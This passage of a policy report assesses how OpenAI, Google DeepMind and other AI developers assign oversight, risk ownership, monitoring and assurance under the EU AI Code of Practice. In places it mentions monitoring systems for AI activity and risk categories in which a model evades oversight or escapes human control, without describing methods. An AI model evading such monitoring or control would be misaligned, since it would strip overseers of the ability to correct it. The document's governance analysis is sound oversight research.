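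Under Section 7, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, may propose changes to the document, as may the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and the executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. OpenAI then presents material updates to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", and publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

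The heading of this part refers to an "approval process", but the text does not identify who approves. Presenting a change to a board for oversight gives the board less control than asking for its consent. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, by comparison, the board approves amendments after consulting the Trust.

### How the Safety Advisory Group advises and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm much more dangerous, and one at the Critical level opens up new routes. The decision on a model goes through these steps:

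1. Staff run automated tests and summarise the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by independent evaluators.
3. For a model above a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could come about, which protections would prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains.
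4. The SAG judges whether the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger protections or a more limited release.
5. OpenAI Leadership, defined as the chief executive or a person he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
6. The SSC can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

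The SAG makes the final decision on a few matters, such as whether the policy covers a borderline model, but it only advises on releases. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of the framework's second version, describes the same division, in which Leadership receives the group's guidance and makes the final decisions.

Leadership may depart from the Safety Advisory Group's advice at any time. The policy sets no conditions for doing so, such as an emergency or a second signature, and Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a decision by withholding its advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve a Risk Report, whereas at OpenAI one person's approval is enough.

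Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair, who makes any decision required of the group. Members serve for one year, and Leadership may reappoint them. A member who keeps objecting to releases can therefore stay on only if the person whose plans they opposed reappoints them.

There is a reasonable case for making such a group advisory. If one executive decides, nobody can later blame a committee, and the Code itself calls for the people who produce a risk to answer for it. Overruling the SAG would also leave a record, since OpenAI undertakes to document the group's decisions and reasoning, lets employees request a summary of its recommendation on a model's capability level, and publishes its reasons for major releases. But the policy does not require Leadership to tell the SSC when it rejects the SAG's advice, so the committee would have to ask, or learn of it through its own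 review of the release.

The standard that the SAG applies is also loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the second version, objected that the sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that its protections work (a level of assurance), and concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, since a High model must at least go through the review. However, two careful groups could disagree on whether the same Safeguards Report was sufficient without either breaking the policy.

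OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This resembles Anthropic's marginal risk argument, but Anthropic requires extra approval from its board and the Trust. OpenAI uses its ordinary decision process, although the SSC could use its approval right to object.

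### The promised update to the Preparedness Framework

By the summer of 2026 the Preparedness Framework was out of date. Not For Private Gain pointed out that it still described a single OpenAI board, although the restructuring had created two. It also contained no safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, and that it would halt further development until it had specified such safeguards.

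OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, said the company was strengthening its safeguards because of the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023.

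Some of the new practices took effect before the new text. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a monitoring system that passes suspicious activity to automated investigators and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting it. The monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Under the Preparedness Framework, Leadership has to find the resources for this substantial overhead.

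OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten framework. Its *Path to Astra* of 1 September designated Astra as Critical and still linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November, and searches found none elsewhere. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the update will change the SAG's role or Leadership's freedom to overrule it.

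OpenAI can argue that it kept to the rule on Critical models, because *Path to Astra* has a separate section on the safeguards such models require. In the 2025 text, OpenAI also said only that it expected an update, without promising one. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising protections "at the moment of need" instead of taking them from standards it had already set. This objection matters particularly for the SAG, because an advisory group can better resist pressure if it can point to a standard that OpenAI adopted before anyone knew which model it would delay.

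The most recent account of OpenAI's practice is its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November. Models now need a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under the 2025 policy the SAG reviews every covered release, but OpenAI now writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The looser wording may only reflect the many small decisions made during training, which a senior group could not review one by one, or it may mean that the SAG's review has become optional.

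### Whether the newer document is weaker

Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and lists four differences, on halting development, outside testing, the SAG's powers and internal models. A comparison of the texts bears out most of this, but it also shows two respects in which the newer document is broader:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
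|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risk areas | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Models at the highest level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable; no express rule on halting development |
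| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it considers it warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek it |
| SAG | Approves threat models, decides on thresholds, judges safeguards | Makes recommendations on whether risk is acceptable |
| Models that only OpenAI uses | Covers significant new agents, and any model at the Critical level | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight |

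OpenAI (2026) answered the general criticism in advance when it published the Frontier Governance Framework. It wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and that the newer framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. On this account, the newer framework sets a minimum, and the stricter rules still apply.

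The account is plausible, but it does not remove the critics' worry. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework, as Not For Private Gain noted, whereas the Preparedness Framework is its own policy and it can rewrite it. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep its strictest promises out of the enforceable document. But some of the listed differences are smaller than they look. The commitment to outside testing was already conditional in 2025, and the SAG has not lost its role, because the Frontier Governance Framework refers to the Preparedness Framework for OpenAI's decision process.

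The difference over internal models matters most under the Code, because Measure 4.2 applies to them too. The version of its Framework that OpenAI gave the AI Office could contain a fuller rule. If it does not, the Framework would be weakest on models still inside the company, which outsiders are also least able to examine.

### Ownership

Sam Altman, the chief executive, is the clearest owner of systemic risk at OpenAI. He or his designate accepts the remaining risk of each release and provides the resources for safety work. Like Dario Amodei at Anthropic, he also runs the whole business, including research and product.

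Two other executives share the work in practice. Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist, a post close to the Code's example of a Head of Research. Amelia Glaese is vice president of research and safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In August she told reporters that teams could not continue some of their work until training runs met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there". If she can enforce that, she has authority over the risk, whether or not any document assigns it to her.

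OpenAI has revealed more than Anthropic about the operational managers below its executives. A spokesperson said in August that separate research leaders cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement. The Code envisages this kind of delegation by research domain. However, these areas leave out harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory, and only partly cover loss of control. The document for regulators also describes an incident response plan and response teams but doesn't make any executive responsible for them, although risk ownership under the Code includes serious incidents.

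The role of OpenAI Ireland Limited adds a legal problem. The owners must belong to the executive side of the Signatory's management body, but if the Irish company is the Signatory, Altman, Pachocki and Glaese might hold no position in it. Read literally, the condition would then require the Irish company to have executives who run research, and a company that only supplies the models would not have them. This reading would defeat the condition's purpose by moving responsibility away from the people who create the risk, and it would penalise any group that serves Europe through a subsidiary. The AI Office could reasonably look at the executives of the whole group instead, but the text does not require it to.

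Whether OpenAI meets the ownership condition is therefore **arguable**. It has the right kind of executives and several suitable managers below them. To meet the condition clearly, it would have to list an owner for each of the four risks and for incidents, and have the Irish company formally assign them that responsibility.

### Support and monitoring

OpenAI has several posts whose holders might have no research or product duties, as the Code requires for this role, but the holders and their reporting lines changed during 2026.

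The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, gave the technical work of evaluating and forecasting risks to a dedicated Preparedness team, which was to report regularly to the SAG. In July 2026, days before the Hugging Face intrusion, the head of safety systems announced that he was leaving, according to Not For Private Gain, which also found significant turnover among OpenAI's other safety staff. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams.

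OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the three research leaders all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now handle different risks, but they disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists.

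Constantin's main criticism was that no single team had an overall view any more. The reporting line to Jain partly addresses this, since one person receives the work on all three subjects. Her position matters more under the Code than the team's name. If safety is her only responsibility and she helps run the company, she could meet the condition. On a sensible reading, leading research into how dangerous a model is would not disqualify her, because the Code's ban concerns work that may itself produce systemic risk.

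Neither point is clear. The spokesperson did not say to whom Jain reports. If she reports to Glaese, whose post combines research and safety, she would be checking risk while answering to someone with an interest in the research going ahead. That would weaken her independence even if her own job met the condition. Glaese could not hold the role, because her title combines duties that the Code requires to be kept separate. It is also unclear whether Jain has replaced the departed head of safety systems, or whether anyone is still Head of Preparedness, a post that appears in the May document but not in the spokesperson's statement.

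The Chief Compliance Officer and the General Counsel have the advantage of having no research or product duties. OpenAI's legal and compliance reviews are a form of monitoring, since they check that its risk functions follow the Frontier Governance Framework. But the Code's role also includes conducting risk assessments, and lawyers would need their own technical staff to do that. The Chief Information Security Officer's remit is probably too narrow.

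The SAG does much of the work the Code describes. It reviews the evidence on each model and is responsible for overseeing how the company carries out the Preparedness Framework. But the role requires an individual, and the SAG is a group. Its chair could fill the role if he or she were a senior executive without conflicting duties. OpenAI does not require this in its policy and expects the post to rotate.

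Support and monitoring at OpenAI is **not shown**. OpenAI has more candidates for the role than Anthropic does, and may need only a small change. It could put Jain or a chief risk officer on its executive team, with a direct line to Altman and the SSC, and state in its Framework that this person monitors all four risks.

### Assurance

OpenAI's outside audits examine its information security controls. They produce SOC 2 Type II reports, which are common among companies that hold customers' data, and support certification under the ISO 27001 security standard. The audits give independent evidence on whether OpenAI protects its model weights, but they do not test whether it identifies dangerous capabilities correctly or responds to them in time.

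Neither framework mentions an internal audit function for systemic risk. A company preparing to sell shares to the public probably has internal auditors for its accounts, and their work could be extended to safety. Under the Preparedness Framework, reports on security assessments go to OpenAI Leadership, whereas the Code calls for assurance to reach the people who supervise the executives.

The closest OpenAI comes to reviewing the whole system is the Framework Assessment in section 7 of the Frontier Governance Framework. At least once every 12 months, OpenAI considers whether the framework is adequate. If it finds that it has not followed the Code, it draws up a plan to correct this. The assessment's subject fits the assurance role well, but the legal department that oversees updates to the framework also determines the factors for assessing it. OpenAI does not require anyone independent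 to take part, nor does it require the results to be reported to the SSC or the Irish board. Those bodies are certain to hear of an assessment only if it leads to a material update.

Much of the other outside input concerns particular models. OpenAI committed to asking government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In a report published in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company describes a network of outside experts who try to make its models misbehave, more than 100 of whom tested GPT-4o before its release. Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025 that OpenAI also planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, whose role would be advisory. These experts can improve an assessment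 but may never learn whether OpenAI acted on their findings.

The four organisations that began embedded assessments in November come closer to providing assurance, because their work includes OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring systems. Their findings would provide stronger assurance if the assessments covered how the SAG and Leadership use the evidence, and if the assessors reported directly to the SSC.

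The Audit & Risk Committee of OpenAI Group PBC, if it exists, might receive such reports, but it could not replace the person who prepares them. It would also have to qualify as another suitable independent body, because it would belong to a different company from the EU provider. The SSC is the better recipient because its mandate covers safety processes.

Assurance is **not shown**, as at Anthropic. Of OpenAI's existing procedures, the annual Framework Assessment would need the least change to meet the condition. OpenAI could have an internal auditor or outside firm carry it out, independently of the legal and safety departments, and send the full results to the SSC and the Irish board, even when no update follows.

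## Google DeepMind: internal safety councils and the Alphabet board

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is a unit of Google. Google LLC is a wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The staff who review Gemini therefore work some way below the directors who can replace the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a special body to protect their mission, whereas Alphabet relies mainly on the ordinary board committees of a public company, which also supervise a search engine, a video platform and a cloud business.

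### The councils inside Google DeepMind

The Responsibility and Safety Council is an internal review group co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility, according to a March 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page. The council advises the research and product teams and evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's public statement of how it intends to develop AI. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described a slightly wider role that also included monitoring emerging risks and reviewing ethics and safety assessments.

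Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. In April 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that this council analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), recommends safety measures and works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible AI, published in February, describes two further bodies. The Launch Review forum approves releases of new models. The AGI Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board.

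| Body | Members or leaders | Subject | Decides or advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Research, projects and collaborations; safety assessments | Advises |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg | Risks of AGI | Recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | Google's report does not list them | Releases of new models | Decides |
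| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors | Long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI | Recommends to the board and management |

Both older councils still had their names in March 2026, although Google left them out of the list of governance forums in its February report. There is no sign that Google has abolished either, but after a reorganisation in the summer it is uncertain who now sits on them. In August Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In September Google moved the unit's responsibility team to another part of the company, and it is unclear whether King went with it.

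### The governance part of the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the latest version Google DeepMind listed at the end of July. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. For each area, Google sets a Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For some areas, it now sets a lower Tracked Capability Level for harm that is significant but not severe.

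A new frontier model goes through these steps:

1. Google tests the model's dangerous capabilities before the first release outside the company.
2. If the model has reached a level, staff develop safeguards and assess the risk that remains. For a critical level they must also write a safety case.
3. The "appropriate governance function" determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Only then may Google release the model externally.
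4. After release, any material update to the safety case goes back to the same function for review.

Google does not identify the governance function. The Launch Review forum is the obvious candidate because it approves model releases, but the Framework does not mention the forum or any council. Version 2.0 of the Framework, from February 2025, gave the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google-wide Trust & Compliance Council a part in approving the company's response when a model neared a critical level, as the Future of Life Institute's comparison shows.

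The section on governance is now three sentences long. Google writes that it has a comprehensive internal governance structure, that responsibilities for risk are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and that the structure includes legal, compliance and safety reviews with ways to escalate a problem. The middle sentence nearly repeats the general duty in Measure 8.1 of the Code, but an outsider cannot use it to check whether Google has fulfilled that duty. A review of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rates it as an improvement overall, mainly because of the new tracked levels and the stronger security. The text on governance, however, is less informative than it was in 2025.

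The unnamed function also has a good deal of discretion. It can weigh what other companies' models already make possible, much like Anthropic's marginal risk argument, but Google does not require extra board approval when this affects the decision. It can also allow a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without a full assessment of critical capabilities. For misuse, Google requires the safeguards only before external release. Internal use needs a decision from the governance function only when it is "high-risk" and the model has reached one of the levels for AI research and misalignment. Measure 4.2 of the Code also applies to development and internal use, and it has no such exception.

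Google does not connect the Framework to the Code or to California's SB 53, but it commits to assessing each year whether the Framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The Code requires Signatories to make a very similar assessment. Because Google has signed the Code, the AI Office should have a fuller account of who is responsible for what, possibly in a separate document.

### Which Google company is the provider

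OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the EU provider of its models, but Google's Framework does not name an EU provider. On the research side, Google LLC is the most likely provider, because Google DeepMind is part of Google. Google Ireland Limited, which contracts with European users of many Google services, could be the company that places the models on the European market. Alphabet is the least likely provider, since it is a holding company and does not offer Gemini under its own name.

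It is unclear from the public record whether Google LLC or Google Ireland Limited is the Signatory, but this matters less here than at OpenAI. In either case, Alphabet's board and its committees belong to a parent company and have to qualify as "suitable independent bodies".

### Two committees with the same three directors

Until October 2025 Alphabet had an Audit and Compliance Committee with a broad mandate. It oversaw the company's major risk exposures, including privacy, security, legal and reputational risks, and civil and human rights. On 22 October 2025 the board replaced it with two committees. The division is visible in the charters that Alphabet publishes, Alphabet's *Audit Committee* and Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee*:

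| | Audit Committee | Risk and Compliance Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Financial matters; operations and infrastructure, particularly reliability, continuity and capacity | Principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks |
| Compliance with laws | Mainly accounting, audit and securities rules | Laws and regulations in the United States and abroad |
| Internal audit | Oversees its independence, performance and annual plan | No stated role |
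| AI named in the charter | No | No |
| Members | Roger Ferguson (chair), Marty Chávez, Robin Washington | The same three |
| Minimum number of meetings | Four a year | Four a year |

Before the split, the Audit Committee would have been the natural choice for the oversight role. Its remit is now too narrow, unless AI models count as infrastructure, which would strain the word. The Risk and Compliance Committee is the better candidate, though its charter covers risks "facing Alphabet and its businesses", while the Code is concerned with harm to the public. These overlap, because a model that helped someone carry out a cyberattack would also bring Alphabet lawsuits and bad publicity. But a committee that considers only Alphabet's exposure might accept a danger for which nobody could hold the company liable.

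The committee's compliance mandate gives a stronger argument. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so a committee that monitors whether Alphabet follows foreign laws must take an interest in whether Google does this properly. But under the charter, the committee "shall not be responsible" for any risks that the board or another committee directly oversees, and Alphabet's board claims oversight of AI.

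However, the committee may also take on topics outside the charter's list of risks, if it or the board chooses. According to Alphabet's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), the committee already oversees the risk of cyberattacks on the company, which the charter doesn't mention. The board could likewise have given it responsibility for systemic risk, by a resolution that outsiders have not seen.

### Shareholder proposals and the board's reply

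Investors have repeatedly asked Alphabet to make these responsibilities explicit. A 2023 proposal for a separate risk oversight committee won 8.4% of the vote, according to the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, an investor coalition (ICCR, 2023). Two years later the board created a committee of roughly that kind. A proposal published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) went further. It would have amended the "purpose" section of the old committee's charter to make the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and ensuring that management fully carried out its AI principles. Such a charter would have largely answered the Code's question about oversight.

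The latest attempt, a proposal on board oversight of AI, came to a vote on 5 June 2026. Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) lists about 461 million votes in favour and 11.9 billion against, or about 3.7% support. Two narrower proposals received more support, with about 12% for one requesting a report on the oversight of data used in AI and about 9% for another on misinformation generated by AI.

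These numbers are weak evidence of whether the board's oversight is adequate. Class B shares carry ten votes each and the widely traded Class A shares carry one, so the result doesn't show how many investors agreed with the proposal. A separate proposal to give all shares equal votes won about 31% of the vote. Many shareholders may also have opposed the AI proposal because they thought the board already provided this oversight.

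The board argued in the proxy statement that the board as a whole is ultimately responsible for overseeing risk, including the strategic, execution and human rights risks of AI. It said that its committees already report to it on legal, policy, operational and reputational risks, and that its directors have enough technical knowledge to deal with AI "without the need for prescriptive mandates". In a response published by ICCR (2026), the supporters pointed out that the October changes had removed human and civil rights from the committee's charter. They also wrote that Alphabet had now explained, for the first time since those changes, that oversight of AI lay with the full board and three committees, which are Audit, Risk and Compliance, and Compensation.

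The board's position has some merit, because AI affects almost everything Alphabet sells and a single committee could not sensibly supervise all of it. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* also allow directors to attend any committee's meetings, so knowledge need not stay in one group. But the supporters' objection is stronger for systemic risk than for AI in general. If four bodies share a subject and none of their published mandates names it, each can reasonably assume that another is examining how Google tests for biological weapons risks. A committee with that task could still leave chips, data centres and advertising to the others.

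### Whether a council of executives can supply oversight

The Code gives councils as an example of a suitable independent body, and Google has several, but its two safety councils are poorly suited to oversight. Ibrahim and King are managers in the unit whose work they review, and Legg is one of its leading scientists. They may be frank with their colleagues, but oversight in Measure 8.1 means supervising the executives, and an internal group of senior staff has no evident power over the head of the unit. Google also describes both councils as advisers. The Launch Review forum does have power, but approving a release is part of managing the risk, so it belongs under ownership.

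The AGI Futures Council comes closest to the Code's oversight role because Alphabet directors take part. But its members from Google's management would be supervising themselves, and it focuses on the long term. Technical safety is only one item on its agenda, which also includes scientific projects and international standards. Because the council makes recommendations to the board, it is better understood as an adviser to the overseers.

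Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee is in a much better position. All three members are independent of management under Nasdaq's rules, and they sit above Google's executives, including Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. The committee can examine any records, question any employee and hire its own advisers at Alphabet's expense. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no comparable published right to outside advice.

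The committee may not be able to give the subject enough attention. Three directors serve on both committees for a group of Alphabet's size, and each has another senior job, two at investment firms and one at the software company Salesforce. The board's two academic scientists, computer scientist John Hennessy and chemical engineer Frances Arnold, are not members. The Code doesn't require minimum hours or a technical background, but its recital says measures should be interpreted by their purpose, so a committee that discussed Gemini's risks for twenty minutes a year would have a weak claim to be suitable.

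Alphabet could also rely on its board as a whole. The Code allows "one or multiple" independent bodies, which seems to permit the shared arrangement that the board described to shareholders. Seven of the ten directors are independent. The other three are Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, so Pichai would help supervise his own decisions. The Code also lists a specific committee as a separate option, which is a further argument against relying on the full board.

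Google's oversight is therefore **arguable**. Suitable people are in place, and the board accepts responsibility for AI risk in general, but no published statement requires any of them to supervise the processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. One sentence in the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter would probably be enough. If a subsidiary signed the Code, Google would still have to deal with Measure 8.2 separately, because the committee reviews whether Alphabet has enough staff and resources for managing risk, while the measure gives that task to the Signatory's own management body.

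### Ownership

Koray Kavukcuoglu is most likely to own systemic risk at Google. He was Google DeepMind's chief technology officer and now runs the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). He closely fits the Code's example of a Head of Research. Pichai is a second candidate because he is responsible for both the research and the products that use it.

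The Framework mentions neither man and no job titles. OpenAI and Anthropic both state which executives make the final decision on risk, whereas Google says only that a forum approves releases and a governance function accepts risk. Kavukcuoglu may well chair the forum and sign every decision, but a group of vice presidents may instead decide, with no single executive accountable for the result.

The research and product sides may divide the responsibility too. The Launch Review forum handles models, while a central system of expert reviews handles the applications Google builds with them. A model that is safe as a chatbot may be more dangerous as an agent that controls a browser, so someone has to be responsible for risks that fall between the two reviews. The Code also requires operational managers for particular risks and someone responsible for responding to serious incidents. Google surely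 has people who do this work, but it does not identify them in its Framework.

For these reasons, the verdict on ownership at Google is **not shown**. This is lower than the verdict for Anthropic or OpenAI, and it reflects what Google publishes more than how the company probably works. Of the Code's four conditions, this may be the easiest for Google to meet. It would have to name in its public Framework the executive responsible for each of the four risks and the managers who report to that executive.

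### Support and monitoring after the move to Global Affairs

The two safety councils fit this role most naturally because they review assessments, watch for new risks and advise the teams that build the models. But the role requires an individual executive without research or product duties, so a council cannot fill it, and Legg's post as a scientist makes him an awkward choice. Ibrahim might qualify if her duties as chief operating officer are administrative. King's title suggests no conflict, but a vice president within one unit of Google may not be senior enough.

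In September 2026, Google moved a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

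The move helps Google under the Code's wording. The testers previously worked in the unit that builds Gemini. Their new organisation does not develop models, so an executive who leads it could carry out risk assessments without also running research. That executive would also have the technical staff that OpenAI's compliance and legal officers would still need.

There is a good practical reason for this separation. In November Kavukcuoglu said that AI models increasingly help build their successors, and that this was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). One of the Framework's critical levels applies when the use of AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate, which Google may judge from information about its own progress. The head of research would therefore have some of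 the best evidence on whether Gemini had reached that level, and also the strongest reason to hope it had not, since reaching it would bring stricter security and a safety case.

Staff still objected to the move. According to Shopifreaks' summary, they told managers that it would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. The second complaint is more serious under the Code, which requires people with these responsibilities to have appropriate access to information. Testers who learn about a model late may examine it competently and still miss how its developers intend to use it. On independence, an organisation that speaks to governments on Google's behalf has its own reason to prefer reassuring results, since a bad finding about Gemini would make its other work harder.

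The team may also cover only some of the four risks. Besides weapons and psychological effects, its work seems to include cyberattacks, because DIGITIMES reported internal concerns that the move could make it harder for the team to identify cybersecurity threats in new models. It is unclear whether the team also deals with loss of control, and Google has not said publicly whether the head of global affairs is responsible for monitoring all four.

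Whether Google fills the support and monitoring role is **arguable** on this evidence. It appears to have a senior executive without research duties whose staff assess at least one major systemic risk, but this depends on press reports of a recent staff move and on the assumption that responsibility moved with the staff. Google could answer most of the staff's objections, without moving anyone back, by giving the team a written right to see models during development and to report directly to the Risk and Compliance Committee.

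### Assurance

Alphabet already has the kind of internal audit department the Code describes. The Audit Committee reviews the appointment of the department's head, and the committee's chair meets that person alone at least once a quarter. The committee also oversees the department's independence and annual plan and reviews any significant problems the auditors report to management. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published anything comparable.

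The department also has some technical skill, as Alphabet reports that a dedicated group of internal auditors independently tests its cybersecurity controls. These auditors may already examine part of what the Code covers, because the protection of model weights, one of the Framework's two main kinds of safeguard, uses Google's common security infrastructure.

It is unknown whether they look at the rest. An auditor of systemic risk would ask, for example, whether Google's alert thresholds give enough warning, whether the testers had enough time and whether the governance function ever refused a release. Neither committee's charter requires such an audit. If one took place, its results would go to the Audit Committee, whose mandate no longer includes most of the relevant risks. This matters less than it seems because the same three directors would receive the results, though they would be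 acting as the committee for finance and infrastructure.

The yearly Framework assessment covers almost the right questions, namely whether the policy is adequate and whether the company follows it. Google sends the results to the "appropriate corporate governance bodies", another phrase that could mean Alphabet's directors or a council of managers. Google does not state who does the assessment. If the team that writes the Framework also assesses it, the assessment is useful as self-criticism but provides weak assurance.

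Outside testing is more visible. For Gemini 3, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the four areas of severe risk then in the policy and an exploratory approach to misalignment. These assessments concern one model, so they do not show that Google's process would catch problems in the next one.

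Assurance at Google is **arguable**, which is better than at Anthropic or OpenAI, where it is not shown. It is Google's strongest point in that the company would have to build the least. The company already has an audit executive who reports to independent directors and has staff who can test technical controls. Alphabet would need to put systemic risk in the annual audit plan, have the auditors carry out or check the Framework assessment, and send the findings to the Risk and Compliance Committee.

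## Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Meta: other structures under the same test

Like Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon are large listed companies with ordinary board committees. xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, Mistral is a French start-up, and Meta has refused to sign the Code. Only Signatories have undertaken to allocate the four responsibilities, so a company's position on the Code should be checked before its committees.

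### Who has signed and who has refused

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies as Signatories of the Code without qualification on 9 September 2026. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

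The Commission mentions xAI separately because the company signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. In July 2025, xAI accepted that part of the Code promotes AI safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

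Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to *AI Act*, a note by the French law firm UGGC Avocats. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. His second objection had some merit on governance, since Article 55 does not mention boards or reporting lines, though the Code that adds them is voluntary.

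The list of signatories was originally longer. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. At least two names on the list that the European Commission (2025) published that August, Accexible and AI Alignment Solutions, no longer appear on it, and the Commission does not explain why.

Commitment 8 may not apply to every company on the list. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that providers that neither develop nor plan a model with systemic risk may choose whether to sign this chapter. Many of the smaller companies on the list are probably in this group.

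### Microsoft: who approves a release

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has the same title as OpenAI's document for regulators but is an unrelated policy. Microsoft first published it in February 2025 and revised it a year later, partly to take account of the Code. A model goes through these steps:

1. Staff test it on general skills such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and planning. Strong results are an early warning of dangerous capabilities.
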